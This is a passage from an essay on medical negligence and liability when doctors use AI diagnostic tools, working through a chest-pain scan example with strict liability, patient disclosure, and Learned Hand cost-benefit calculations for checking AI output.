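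A doctor who always agrees with the Oracle is at risk only when it is wrong, and one who always disagrees is at risk only when it is right. If she bears the full loss in either case, agreeing is safer for her once the Oracle is right more than half the time. If the manufacturer would bear half the loss when she follows wrong advice, that threshold falls to a third. Wei and colleagues fear that doctors will stop using their own judgement and agree to protect themselves, a new form of defensive medicine.

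This seems to contradict Price and colleagues, who expected liability to make doctors reject AI advice. The two groups differ because Price and colleagues assume a court will accept usual care as a defence, while Wei and colleagues assume it will accept agreement with the machine. The doctor in the chest pain example would order the scan under the first assumption and skip it under the second. Experiments with mock jurors and other laypeople give the second assumption some support.

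With the AI Colleague, the doctor is fully responsible, because she could have spotted a bad explanation. She reduces her risk by assessing each output herself, provided she is careful enough. The formula rates her diligence from 0 to 1, and with perfect explanations she needs a score above 0.5. The required score depends heavily on the quality of the explanations. If the tool is right 98% of the time and its explanations are only half as good as perfect ones, she needs a score of 0.98. Almost every doctor would then do better to agree with the tool automatically, as with the Oracle.

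The model also assumes that explanations help doctors detect errors, which is the point in dispute. And it leaves out some of what a doctor can do with an Oracle. She can examine the patient or order a blood test and disagree only when the result gives her a reason, rather than always agreeing or always disagreeing.

Wei and colleagues point out that explanations also benefit manufacturers by shifting responsibility to the doctor. They propose holding the manufacturer liable instead if an explanation misrepresents how the tool reached its output and a careful doctor could not have known. This is a sensible limit, but the doctor would have to prove that the explanation was inaccurate, which is difficult even for researchers.

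### Strict liability

Strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, would avoid most of these questions. The barrister Robert Kellar makes a case for imposing it on hospitals and other healthcare institutions. A patient can seldom tell how an error in an opaque AI system arose or who was responsible. Institutions already pay for their employees' negligence, and they can insure against the risk more easily than patients can. Kellar also suggests that a doctor who uses AI is more like a family doctor referring a patient to a specialist than a consultant supervising a junior, and we do not usually blame the family doctor for the specialist's mistake.

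Under this rule the man's family would be paid without anyone having to decide whether the doctor was careless. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) reports a complaint from Medical Protection, which defends British doctors, that these doctors could otherwise become the "liability sink" for AI. The American Medical Association has a similar concern.

However, strict liability for AI alone could discourage hospitals from using the safer method. Suppose the tool and the doctors each decide against a scan for 10,000 patients, and the tool misses 200 tears while the doctors miss 500. If courts would find a tenth of the doctors' misses negligent, the hospital would pay for 50 misses if it relied on the doctors and 200 if it used the tool.

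One solution is to compensate every patient with a missed tear, whether a person or an AI missed it. Berz thinks limited no-fault schemes may be worth considering where opacity makes it impracticable to establish who was responsible. A narrower solution is to hold the hospital strictly liable only for errors that a competent doctor working without AI would have avoided. The family would win on that basis too, since a competent doctor would have ordered the scan. But this brings back the argument about what competent doctors do, which strict liability was meant to avoid. It also gives less guidance than negligence law about how carefully to check AI outputs, a problem Spanish police already face. The EU's presumptions of defect are a compromise that eases the patient's burden of proof without removing it.

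### Telling the patient

In *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, Rodriguez (2026) argues that American doctors should have to tell patients when AI plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision, rather than serving as a background tool. American courts already treat the involvement of a different surgeon, a trainee or an outside company that reads a scan as relevant to consent. The rule would not require a technical explanation or give patients a right to refuse AI.

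One objection to relying on disclosure is that a frightened patient with chest pain cannot judge a neural network. The UK taskforce also says that telling a client about AI does not excuse a lawyer's lack of reasonable skill, and the same should apply to doctors who disclose AI use to patients.

Disclosure could still have helped in this case if the doctor had gone beyond "we use AI" and told the man that doctors usually scan patients like him, that the software advised against a scan, and that about one in 50 such patients has a dangerous tear. He would probably then have asked for the scan. *Montgomery* may already require something similar in England, because a scan that most doctors would order is surely a reasonable alternative. Berz thinks a doctor may also have to warn a patient who belongs to a group for which the tool is known to be less accurate, but perhaps not if nobody has tested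 the tool on that group.

### When checking pays

Most of these proposals assume that checking an output improves the decision, but checking can also make the decision worse, because a doctor who reviews good advice will sometimes reject it by mistake.

Suppose software chooses between two antibiotics, and giving either one wrongly would do the same harm. The software is wrong 2% of the time. A doctor who reviews its choices catches half the errors but also overturns 2% of the correct choices. In 100 cases, she corrects one of the two errors and overturns about two of the 98 correct choices, so about three patients get the wrong antibiotic instead of two.

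Checking reduces the number of errors only if

pd > (1 − p)o.

If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, the doctor's review reduces errors only if the share of the AI's errors she catches is more than 49 times the share of its correct choices she overturns. Her ratio is only 25, so her review adds more errors than it removes. This can happen even if she is careful, because the AI makes 49 correct choices for every error.

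| Check | p | d | o | Errors removed per 100 | Errors added per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the same data | 2% | 50% | 2% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Independent evidence | 2% | 80% | 0.5% | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Reviewing the same data, less accurate software | 10% | 50% | 2% | 5.0 | 1.8 |

Independent evidence helps a doctor both catch the software's wrong choices and accept its correct ones. If she only rereads the same notes, an ambiguous entry that misled the software may mislead her too, and she may object to a correct choice simply because it surprises her. A laboratory culture shows which antibiotic kills the bacteria, so it will usually contradict a wrong choice, which raises d, and confirm a right one, which lowers o. With the figures in the second row, errors fall from 2 in 100 to about 0.9 in 100.

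The last row shows why local validation matters. The same review does harm when the software is wrong 2% of the time and helps when it is wrong 10% of the time, so a doctor cannot tell whether her review helps without knowing the local error rate.

The average can also hide groups of patients for whom checking is worthwhile, which partly answers Berz's concern about minorities. Suppose the software is wrong for 11% of pregnant patients, who make up a tenth of the total, and for 1% of everyone else, so that its overall error rate is still 2%. Reviewing the prescriptions of 100 pregnant patients would remove 5.5 errors and add 1.8. Reviewing those of 100 other patients would remove 0.5 and add 2.0. The hospital should have doctors review pregnant patients' prescriptions, but review other patients' only when the doctors have new evidence.

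### Unequal harms and the Learned Hand test

For the man with chest pain, a missed tear is far worse than an unnecessary scan. The scan costs money and exposes him to some radiation, but a missed tear can kill him. Even a doctor who only reviews the same data would catch one tear per 100 patients, while ordering two unnecessary scans. That review is clearly worth doing even though it adds more errors than it removes.

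Hand gave judges a way to weigh such things in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor. A precaution is due if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < PL.

For a check on AI output, P is the chance that the check prevents a harmful error, which is pd. The burden must include the correct outputs that the check spoils. If C is the cost of the check itself and N is the harm from overturning a correct output, the check is due when

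C + (1 − p)oN < pdL.

Suppose the doctor's review takes $50 worth of her time, an unnecessary scan costs $1,000 including the radiation risk and the delay to other patients, and a missed tear costs $2 million. The left side comes to about $70 and the right side to $20,000, so she clearly should have reviewed the advice.

The test also shows that scanning him, as her colleagues would have done, was a better precaution than a review. A scan costs $1,000 and avoids an expected loss of $40,000 (2% of $2 million). Even if treatment saved only half the patients whose tears the scan found, the scan would be worth far more than it cost. The tool's advice was better than the average doctor's prediction, but neither was good enough to replace a scan. On these figures, scanning is worthwhile for any patient whose risk is above 1 in 2,000, and patients whom the tool clears have a risk of 1 in 50.

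The tool could still reduce the number of scans if it identified a group of patients whose risk of a tear was below 1 in 2,000. The hospital would need strong evidence for that, because even if it scanned 6,000 such patients and found no tears, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,000.

English courts do not use Hand's formula, though Berz notes that they weigh the same factors. In *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), the Court of Appeal upheld a finding that a family doctor was negligent for not sending a man with a head injury back to hospital, even though an expert supported the decision. The risk of a bleed was small, but the consequences were so serious that the decision could not be logically defended. The chest pain doctor could likewise be found negligent even if some of her colleagues trusted the tool.

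The result changes when the tool recommends a scan and the doctor wants to cancel it. Suppose the tool recommends scans for 100 patients, 10 of whom have a tear. If doctors cancelled half the unnecessary scans and 2% of the necessary ones, they would avoid 45 unnecessary scans, saving $45,000. But they would also miss 0.2 tears on average, at a cost of $400,000. A doctor should therefore need much less evidence to add a scan than to cancel one. Spain has a similar rule for its police, who may raise VioGén's risk rating but not lower it.

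Hand's test can be useful for opaque AI, although Berz argues that it is of little use because nobody can estimate the risk in an individual case without access to the data and the algorithm. A hospital can measure p by comparing outputs with what later happened to patients. It can measure d and o by giving doctors old cases with known outcomes and counting how many errors they catch and how many correct outputs they overturn. The figures would be rough, particularly if doctors are more alert in a test than on a busy night. They would also describe groups of similar patients rather than an individual. But the two sides of the calculation often differ so much that rough figures are enough. In the chest pain case, the scan would still be worth ordering if the harm from a missed tear were 20 times smaller.
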